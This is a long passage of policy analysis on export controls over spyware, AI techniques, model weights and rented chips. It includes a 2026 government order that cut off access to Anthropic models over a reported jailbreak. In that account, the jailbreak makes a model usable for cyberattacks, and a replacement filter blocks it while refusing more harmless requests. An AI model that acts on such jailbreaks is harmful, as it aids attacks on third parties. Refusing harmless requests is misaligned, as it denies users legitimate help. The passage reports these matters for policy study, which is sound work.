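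Some supporters of export controls accepted that the controls would not end the spyware trade, and that companies outside the Wassenaar countries would keep selling. But they argued that spyware from member countries was often more sophisticated than the alternatives, so refusing an export license could still deprive a repressive government of a valuable tool.

### The exemptions and the American rule

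The first American attempt to get the other members' consent failed in December 2016. A year later, the other members accepted three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes.

One change replaced the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which is closer to what a spyware operator does. Another exempted software that only provides ordinary updates that a system's owner or administrator has authorized.

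The third change, the most important for researchers, exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entry. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. The researcher in Boston could now explain the browser flaw to the German company without a license.

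These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. They do not cover two researchers who discuss an exploit out of scientific interest if neither is responsible for repairing the flaw. They also have no obvious exact equivalent in AI. A browser usually has an identifiable owner who can repair a flaw for everyone. A researcher who finds a new way to remove a model's safeguards could tell the developer, but if the weights are public, the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

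BIS published its own rule in October 2021 and postponed its effective date from January to March 2022. The rule added a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for exchanges that the international exemptions do not cover. The exception lets exporters send the controlled items to most countries without a license, so the researcher in Boston can now explain the exploit to an independent colleague in Germany.

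The exception does not apply to Iran, North Korea and a few other countries under comprehensive restrictions. Exporters also generally need a license for government customers in a wider group of countries, which includes Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman, all on Hacking Team's client list. They also need one for private customers in a smaller group of countries that includes China, with exceptions for banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

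The rule treats conversations inside the United States more leniently than communication abroad. An engineer in California can explain an exploit to a Chinese colleague in the same office without a license, as long as the colleague is not acting for the Chinese government. Emailing the explanation to that colleague in Shanghai would normally require a license. This exemption removes much of the burden on companies with international staff, but it also allows someone to learn a technique in California and take it home.

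The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of the newly listed items would qualify for the exception and 50 would need a license. It added 120 shipments of related items already on the list to those 50, for a total of 170 new applications. At just under half an hour each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year. The estimate covers the time spent filling in forms, but not the time spent working out whether a form is needed. BIS had no export data for the new entries and derived the number of shipments partly from total American exports of telecommunications and computer services.

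Like the proposal from Anderson and the groups, the final rule depends mainly on who the customer is. It took almost eight years to reach, and it controls know-how but leaves most exchanges of it unrestricted. Its success depends on whether the remaining restrictions affect the customers they target, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to identify itself when it asks an American researcher for help.

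### A hacking contest in Tokyo

The clearest case of the rules deterring research is HP's withdrawal from a Pwn2Own contest, in which researchers win prizes by breaking into popular phones and programs. HP sponsored Pwn2Own through its Zero Day Initiative, bought the flaws researchers demonstrated, and immediately reported them to the affected companies. In September 2015, the organizer of the PacSec conference in Tokyo announced that HP would not take part in that November's mobile contest there because of Japan's version of the rules (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*).

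HP confirmed the reason in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, blaming the complexity of getting import and export licenses in real time. During the contest, information about each flaw had to pass quickly from the researcher to HP and then to the phone's maker, possibly across three countries. Jewel Timpe, an HP research manager, told Threatpost that there was "no clear path to do that easily and quickly." HP reportedly spent about $1 million on legal advice. Timpe would not confirm this figure, though Ruiu said it was "not a joke".

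HP said the wording changed its behavior and explained how, which is good evidence that it did. The episode is much weaker evidence that flaws went unrepaired. Ruiu looked for other sponsors and planned to hand the flaws directly to the phone makers' representatives in Japan, so nothing would have to cross a border during the contest. HP had sponsored the Vancouver contest that spring and expected to return, and both Ruiu and Timpe found Canada's rules clearer than Japan's.

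In August 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced that the program would return to the city that November, with more than $500,000 in prizes. Wassenaar members did not agree on the research exemptions until December 2017, so the organizers must have found a way to work under the older text. By then the Zero Day Initiative belonged to another company, Trend Micro, whose lawyers may have judged the risk differently. The rules did deter the organizers in this case, but only temporarily, and uncertainty contributed as much as the prohibition itself.

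Most of the other evidence consists of predictions. The American draft never took effect, so the hundreds of comments on it describe what people expected. The effect would be easier to measure in Europe, where the European version applied for about three years before the international exemptions. But a researcher who decided not to email a colleague would leave no record, and nobody appears to have counted such decisions.

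### Licenses for known spyware

Researchers had good reason to complain about the wording, but it does not explain why spyware companies kept selling. The drafters wanted to control products like FinSpy and Hacking Team's Remote Control System, and their text covered the systems that operate them. Stopping sales then depended on companies applying for licenses and officials being willing to refuse them.

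Wassenaar leaves decisions about individual exports to each government. Western countries had a stricter arrangement during the Cold War, in which members could review and veto one another's exports. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that Wassenaar has no such mechanism. A country can therefore agree to control spyware and then approve every sale.

European governments approved most applications to export surveillance technology. In 2017 a group of European news organizations led by the Dutch site De Correspondent reported that the countries that answered its questions had approved 317 applications since 2014 and refused 14, an approval rate of about 96%. The figures cover several kinds of equipment besides intrusion software, and companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the rate is an imperfect measure of how permissive officials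 were. But it gives little sign that the new controls had sharply restricted the trade.

Italy's treatment of Hacking Team illustrates how much depended on officials, whose decisions changed while the definition of intrusion software stayed the same. In late 2014 the economics ministry briefly stopped the company's exports over human rights concerns, then relented after the company objected. It later gave Hacking Team a general authorization to export to many countries. In March 2016, eight months after the leak revealed who the customers were, the ministry revoked that authorization and required a separate license for each sale outside the European Union.

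Hacking Team lost customers after the leak, and new owners took it over in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento's spyware in attacks on organizations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version. Italy's restrictions on the company had not ended its business or its access to the relevant know-how.

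### The case against FinFisher

Germany went further and brought criminal charges. In summer 2017, FinSpy appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign's website, disguised as an app for anti-government demonstrators. In July 2019 the ECCHR and three other organizations filed a criminal complaint, alleging that FinFisher had exported FinSpy without a license. Prosecutors searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and later seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022.

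On May 3, 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with intentionally selling surveillance software outside the European Union without the necessary licenses, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023). DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) identifies the customer as Turkey's intelligence service. Their companies allegedly falsified export documents to hide the destination, and the investigation involved authorities in Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania, according to Duane Morris' *Germany* (2023). No verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

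The case is the strongest evidence that export law can hurt a spyware company. Prosecutors seized FinFisher's money before any conviction, and the company collapsed. But the charges came almost six years after the fake website appeared, and the Turkish government had the software in the meantime.

The investigators also had evidence that they would lack in a case about a technique. A copy of FinSpy was on a public website, where experts could examine it and trace it to its maker. The alleged sale involved companies, payments and export documents. A private conversation about one of FinFisher's methods might have left no such evidence. The technology entry would have covered that conversation, but no prosecution based on that entry alone appears to be public.

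### Friendlier governments and outside sellers

A spyware company can also choose where to do business. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator. Sara Hamou, a specialist in setting up offshore companies, played a key role in establishing the company's base in Cyprus, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. After Cypriot police began investigating another of Dilian's companies in 2019, he moved much of the business to Greece.

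Cyprus and Greece both apply the European Union's control list, so Dilian did not need to find a country with a weaker definition. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, which has a history of political repression. The rule already covered Predator, so better wording would not have prevented the sale, although more public reporting of licenses might have made it harder to approve.

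An EU law that took effect in September 2021 lets member governments require a license to export unlisted surveillance products if the products may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This reduces the need to describe every technology in advance, but each government still decides how often to use the power.

Other sellers are outside the arrangement. Ruohonen and Kimppa listed Brazil, China and Israel among the important countries that had not joined by 2019. Countries outside it may still have their own controls. Israel's defense ministry licenses spyware exports under Israeli law, and it approved NSO Group's sales of its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. In November 2021, after international criticism, the ministry reportedly cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell such tools from 102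 to 37. As in Italy, the policy changed because officials became less willing to approve sales.

Brokers and resellers make it even harder to identify buyers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that they have helped the spyware trade expand despite regional export controls and bans.

### From listing software to naming companies

The United States increasingly acted against particular companies. BIS added NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, to the Entity List in November 2021, two weeks after it published the intrusion software rule. Sending a listed organization goods, software or technology covered by American export law requires a license, which BIS usually refuses. The Commerce Department has also blacklisted Intellexa and related companies (thetimes.gr, 2026).

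A listing cuts off a foreign company's American supplies, such as computers or purchased exploits, and makes banks and investors wary, but it cannot stop the company from selling its own spyware. NSO stayed in business, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had taken control.

Financial sanctions go further, because they freeze a person's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with that person. The Treasury Department sanctioned Dilian and Hamou in March 2024 and Felix Bitzios, another Intellexa executive, that September. ICIJ reports that the measures did not stop Intellexa. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou in late 2025.

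On February 26, 2026, a court in Athens convicted Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and a fourth defendant, Giannis Lavranos, after 39 hearings. It sentenced each to eight years in prison but suspended the sentences pending appeal. The judge also agreed to send the records to prosecutors for further investigation, To Vima reported. The convictions were for violating the secrecy of communications and illegally accessing information systems, so prosecutors had to prove what had happened to people's phones in Greece, not that anyone had exported a controlled product or technique.

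Restricting exports to named companies avoids the problem of defining the controlled technology, which occupied the United States from 2013 to 2021. BIS did not have to decide whether Microsoft's Detours was intrusion software before it restricted exports to NSO. It could also add a foreign AI laboratory to the Entity List and block American companies from sending it private advice on any training technique. But the Entity List does not cover published research, so the laboratory could still read about a new training method online and use it.

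## Rules that list AI algorithms for export control

The Entity List names customers without defining the technology. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress also directed the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. The department's first draft list of areas to examine included most of modern AI.

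### The 2018 request for comment

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (November 19, 2018) requested public comment on how to decide which technologies to control. It listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight, and gave 11 examples under AI, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, natural language processing, and planning software for scheduling or playing games. Every current language model is a neural network, and most of the retraining experiments described earlier used reinforcement learning. A license requirement that used these terms would have covered chess programs as well as missile targeting systems.

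The bureau wanted to find specific technologies within these categories, not control everything in them. The act required it to consider how far other countries had developed each technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. The bureau also did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, so a published learning algorithm would have stayed outside the rules even if the bureau had listed "reinforcement learning".

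Companies, academics and other experts sent 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a report for a commission that advises Congress on China. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) compared controls on openly available AI to controls on electricity, because phones, thermostats and music services already used machine learning. It also warned that deemed export rules would require laboratories to separate American staff from foreign colleagues before anyone discussed a controlled subject.

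The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), written for members that included Google, Microsoft and Facebook, called broad controls futile because companies and researchers were developing the same technologies abroad. It pointed out that a license requirement can work as a ban even when officials approve most applications, since a fast-moving project may not be able to wait for approval. The association wanted BIS to control a technology only if nobody abroad had it and it was "required" to develop something that gave the United States a specific military advantage, and few training methods would meet both conditions for long.

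The Center for Data Innovation wanted no export controls on AI and expected foreign firms to take any sales that American firms lost. Many of these commenters represented companies that sold AI products or opposed limits on the internet in general, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. Jason Matheny's objection is stronger evidence because he favored strict controls elsewhere. He directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research center on technology and national security. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) argued that nobody could write a practical list of the principles, algorithms, weights and data sets that make up AI software. A vague rule would lead careful researchers to share less than the law allowed and give careless ones an excuse to ignore it.

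### No general list

By June 2021 the bureau still had no final list. In 2018 it had given an advisory committee the job of identifying emerging technologies, but the committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020. Rafaelof concluded that the Commerce Department had failed to carry out its responsibilities.

One reason she wanted a list was that it could help officials review foreign purchases of AI startups, even if the startups' methods were already spreading. Rules from 2020 require foreign investors to notify a government committee before investing in certain American companies that have technology on an export control list.

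In February 2022, Matthew Borman, a senior official at the bureau, said it no longer planned to make a complete list (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). In May, the bureau also dropped the distinction between "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, terms it had twice asked the public to help define, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*.

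In the law review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that agencies declined to impose substantial controls on AI software because many would not have worked. That may be right, but the bureau made even less progress on foundational technologies as a whole, including those easier to define and guard than software. Slow committees and disagreement between agencies could also explain much of this record.

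The Bureau of Industry and Security did add narrower items. Its *Emerging Technology Division* lists 46 that it controlled under the 2018 mandate after other countries agreed, including toxins, chemical precursors and software for designing advanced chips. None is a general AI method. One names a family of encryption algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, but does so under an entry for equipment.

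### Software for training on satellite images

The United States introduced only one control under the mandate without waiting for other countries, and it was about training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect on January 6, 2020, and required a license for every destination except Canada. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. The software needed a license only if it did all of the following:

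- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- adjust the examples to a standard scale, color and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

Suppose a company sold a program that learned to find missile launchers in satellite photographs after an analyst outlined a few examples. If the program worked in the way the rule describes, the company would have needed a license to sell it in France. A researcher's script that read the same labeled images from a folder and trained an equally good network would have fallen outside the entry because, like most training scripts, it had no graphical interface.

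This precision made the rule easy to follow and kept it from covering ordinary research, but it also let developers avoid the rule by leaving out just one of the four features. The entry covered only software; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table where it appears, lists no corresponding technology. An engineer could have explained the method to a foreign colleague without a license under this rule, but would have needed one to hand over unpublished source code.

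The listing was set to last a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could extend it twice if the government asked other countries to adopt the same control. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the pandemic prevented the members from meeting formally in 2020 and left too little time to discuss it in 2021, according to the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The members never reached consensus. A senior official could have extended the control again by finding that this was in the national interest, but the bureau let it expire in January 2023.

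CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulations checked in June 2026, still lists the entry beside its expiry date. A reader who missed the date could easily think the control was in force. Exporters can now send the software to most countries without a license, though the rules on embargoed destinations and forbidden users still apply.

The wording shows how specific the government had to be before it was willing to restrict AI training software on its own. To judge whether the rule kept anything from a foreign army, one would need to know how many companies applied for licenses, how many the bureau refused, and whether the refused customers found or wrote a substitute. The rule and its extensions contain none of this information. The failure at Wassenaar is also hard to interpret, because any member can block a proposal for reasons unrelated to its merits.

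### A bill to cut AI ties with China

On January 29, 2025, nine days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to impose much broader controls. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* describes a ban on importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. The bill would also forbid American companies to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies, or to invest in Chinese AI development.

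The research ban would make any AI project with a Chinese company illegal, so officials would not have to decide which methods were dangerous. They could also find some violations easily, since research papers list their authors' employers. But the ban would also cover a joint project on reading tumor scans. It would not stop a Chinese company from reading American papers unless the government treated publication as an export to China and defended that position in court.

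In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue that the bill could damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* focuses on models that anyone can download. To comply with export controls, their developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access, and a foreign buyer could still use an intermediary. The article recommends assessing each model's risk before release and restricting only the more dangerous ones.

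The import ban would disrupt more research now than it would have then, because American researchers use Chinese open-weight models in many of their experiments. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiScan's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action as of July 2026.

### China's catalogue and the sale of TikTok

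China has listed AI methods in the broad terms that the United States considered and abandoned. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. On August 28, 2020, it added several kinds of AI to the part that requires a license, including speech recognition and "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". The quoted phrase describes the recommendation systems that choose what to show each user of a video, news or shopping app.

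Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. TikTok's recommendation system was widely considered its most valuable part. Under the new rules, a sale that included the system needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's, and ByteDance said it would comply with them. Chinese law requires the owner of a restricted technology to get preliminary approval before negotiating seriously with a foreign buyer, and a license after signing the contract. Officials can therefore stop a sale before the buyer receives any code.

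The Chinese government revised the catalogue again in December 2023 and July 2025. Those revisions covered subjects such as rare earths and battery materials, and recommendation technology stayed on the list. Under the agreement that took effect in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20% of a new American joint venture and licensed the algorithm to it. The venture planned to retrain the algorithm on data from American users.

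The catalogue restricted ByteDance's code and the sale of its business much more than it restricted a technique. Engineers outside China already knew how to build recommendation systems, and YouTube, Instagram and others ran their own. In 2022, while the restriction was in force, ByteDance engineers published a paper on Monolith, one of the company's recommendation systems. A competitor could learn from the paper how such a system updates itself as users watch and click, but could not get ByteDance's working code, its data or the engineers who kept the system running.

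Like the alleged FinSpy exports, such a sale is also easier to trace than a conversation, and the Chinese government can punish ByteDance's staff in China. But it is hard to tell how much the catalogue itself contributed, because Beijing had other ways to pressure ByteDance, and American presidents and courts repeatedly delayed a forced sale for their own reasons.

The purchase of Manus raises the same difficulty. Manus makes AI agents, and its founders had moved the company from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. Only part of that review concerned technology, and the ministry was again dealing with the sale of a company, this time one that had already left China.

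### Data and models built for one purpose

An export control list entry can cover an AI method without naming it. The lists already cover many weapons and surveillance products, along with the related software and know-how. In 2026, SIPRI analyst Kolja Brockmann found that the parts of an AI system these entries could cover depend on how far its development has progressed, because a system usually becomes more specialized at each stage.

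A general learning algorithm usually fails the "required" test, but the training data for a tank detector may pass it. Someone has to choose the images, label the objects and decide which mistakes matter, and these choices show what the model is for. A collection of 50,000 thermal images of tanks, labeled with each tank's type and the weak points in its armor, has few civilian uses. The trained model may be even more specialized.

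Arms companies often collect and label their own data or pay someone to do it, which helps officials establish the data's purpose. The approach works less well when a company buys a general-purpose model and puts it into a weapon. As SIPRI notes, it also works less well for training on large amounts of unlabeled data. Label-free methods could make that exception more important, because fewer human labels leave less evidence of what the developer intended.

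SIPRI expects enforcement to be hard even where the law is clear, because authorities would need specialized audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some researchers and companies may not realize they are exporters.

SIPRI recommends that governments publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models count as "required" or "specially designed". Governments could also say which uses of AI, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger controls, and add list entries for sensitive products such as facial recognition systems. These entries could include technical thresholds, which would make it easier to classify the data and models behind the products. Governments could also widen their catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items. Under the international standards, catch-all controls on items for military use apply mainly to countries under a United Nations arms embargo, which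 leaves out many armies that might misuse AI.

Most of these proposals avoid the problem that defeated the 2018 effort because they start from a product or use and cover the AI behind it. They would help against a company that sells a targeting model to an abusive army, but would rarely apply to a laboratory that develops a better way to train language models in general.

### The case for controlling chip-making equipment

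CSET reached a similar conclusion about general algorithms six years earlier and proposed controlling something else. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) compared general AI software to a machine shop that can make many specialized tools. Flynn thought existing law already covered the specialized software that mattered, such as software for surveillance or weapons. Flynn also thought controls on general AI software would fail because companies gave it away to attract users and train future employees.

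Flynn's paper assumed that AI systems had a single narrow purpose and needed enormous data sets labeled by people. Language models now do thousands of different tasks, and developers can fine-tune them without human labels. Both changes make a general method even harder to classify by its use. Leading companies do have a commercial reason to help enforce a control on the training methods they now keep secret, but the basic software libraries are still free.

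Flynn recommended controlling the machines that make advanced chips. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94% of the world's chip-making equipment. A single firm made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It produced only a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each. Such large, expensive machines are easy to define and track. They are also hard to steal, and someone who obtained the plans would still need years of manufacturing experience to build one.

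Neither Matheny nor Flynn wanted broad controls on chips at that stage. When American rules stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Flynn expected the same to happen with AI chips unless the United States and its allies first restricted the equipment needed to make substitutes. But replacing one kind of chip for one prestigious project is easier than supplying a whole industry.

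Equipment controls limit how many chips a country can make, and so how widely its laboratories can use the training techniques they learn, but they do not stop anyone from learning those techniques. The limit matters most for methods that help only in very large training runs, and hardly affects the label-free methods, which need few chips.

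## Controls on model weights, model access and computing power

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added controls on the weights of the strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials chose to control chips and weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public, or rivals can work them out, but nobody can produce a leading model's weights without thousands of advanced chips.

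### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The rule required a license to send a closed model's weights to any other country if the developer had used at least 10^26 operations to train it, including any fine-tuning. BIS treated the amount of computing as a rough measure of a model's ability. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning, would take 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations, so 29,000 such chips would take about 100 days.

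Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store weights in most of the world without a license if they met security conditions, and their foreign employees could work on the weights. BIS would normally refuse licenses to everyone else. The rule also covered closed weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

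Published weights needed no license. Anyone could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a license, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 950 million tokens, the largest example worked out earlier, takes about 1/400,000 of 2 × 10^25 operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal it. This was sensible, but the license requirement would stop applying to each closed model once open models caught up. Epoch AI measured an average lag of about four months in 2026. At that rate, the requirement would have lasted about four months for a new model.

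How quickly open models catch up depends partly on how quickly techniques spread. The bureau attributed closed models' lead partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", but its new list entry covered only weights. Better techniques would also have made the threshold outdated, and the draft treaty's limits on training runs had the same problem. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take an eighth as many two years later.

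The exemption for published weights also created an odd incentive to publish them. A Malaysian company that used American chips to train a model above the threshold would need a license to send the weights to a customer in India, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that countries outside the favored group might therefore turn to open models, where China was already the largest contributor.

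Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Much of the opposition from industry and foreign governments was to the rule's limits on chip sales, which allowed most countries roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. BIS did not delete the entry on weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody ever had to comply with the entry, so there are no license decisions or violations to show whether it would have worked.

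### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

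On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. The letter did not mention Fable. Mayer Brown notes that on the same day another AI developer, which was under no such order, announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both Anthropic models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

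The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

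Anthropic thought the danger was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

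The trusted partner was Amazon, whose researchers had written the report on the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon's report also included one working exploit, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. If these results are right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted the order lifted, so an outside comparison would be stronger evidence. Despite its findings, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests.

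The order, a single letter to one company, cut off access to the model worldwide within hours. Its effect was extremely broad because Anthropic knew its users' accounts but not their citizenship. The government could do nothing comparable about the jailbreak, which was a technique and, according to Anthropic, simple enough to explain in a sentence.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds: the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the catch-all rule on military intelligence, which applies to China, Russia and certain other countries. Officials could reasonably worry that a foreign spy agency would use Fable, but the government had never before used the catch-all rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls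 Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern particular customers, such as Chinese companies buying chip-making equipment.

The government also had to treat using a model as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable a question sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies had relied on those opinions for years. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none.

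The argument for the government's position is that a model's answers can reveal something about it. A foreign laboratory could ask Fable millions of questions and use the answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed export rules exclude object code. This is a good argument from the text of the regulations, though the comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

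Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. This would justify requiring Anthropic to block dangerous answers. It would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the company's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, since weights are an item that someone can send or steal. But it would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to fix a jailbreak.

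Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on June 23, had lost access to Fable because some of its developers worked from Canada. Legion argued that no entry on the control list covered models that customers use over the internet, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access. BIS could therefore make the same claim again, and the next company to receive a letter would have no court ruling to rely on.

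The government could avoid some of these objections by publishing a rule for all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using the temporary category that once held the software for training on satellite images, with technical thresholds to define which models it covers. That would give companies some warning, but BIS would still need to establish that remote use is an export.

### Renting chips abroad

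A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent them by the hour from a data center in Malaysia or Singapore. It uploads its code and data, then downloads the finished weights. For years this was a large gap in chip controls. The U.S. government tried to close it with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

The rule restricts the chips themselves, which avoids the question of whether remote access is an export. A seller needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that already owns the chips also needs a license if it starts providing that much computing power to such companies. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future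 export restrictions." The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that someone will divert them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. The 2025 rule had allowed most countries 790 million units, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100s, so 12 million is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. They could do the $1,000 retraining run described earlier in about 11 minutes if the work divided evenly among them.

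The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a leading model on rented chips, but hardly affects fine-tuning an existing one. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large training run among them. A laboratory could still run separate experiments at several unconnected centers, and many experiments on training methods are small enough to run this way.

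The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the prediction assumed a complete cutoff, whereas the rule still allows smaller rentals and licensed ones. Even so, the report is better evidence of a substantial delay than any available for a control on techniques. Moonshot already knows how to train a strong model, but the report suggests that it would struggle to do so as often with fewer chips. Measures against distillation might also slow Chinese laboratories, which makes the effect of chips harder to isolate.

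### Few holders and visible hardware

These controls are possible because a few companies own what the government wants to restrict. Developers of closed models already guard their weights for commercial reasons, so a license rule mostly requires them to keep doing so. Restrictions on access conflict with their business, which is selling it. But the developers run the servers, so Anthropic could obey an order it opposed without anyone having to find and confiscate copies.

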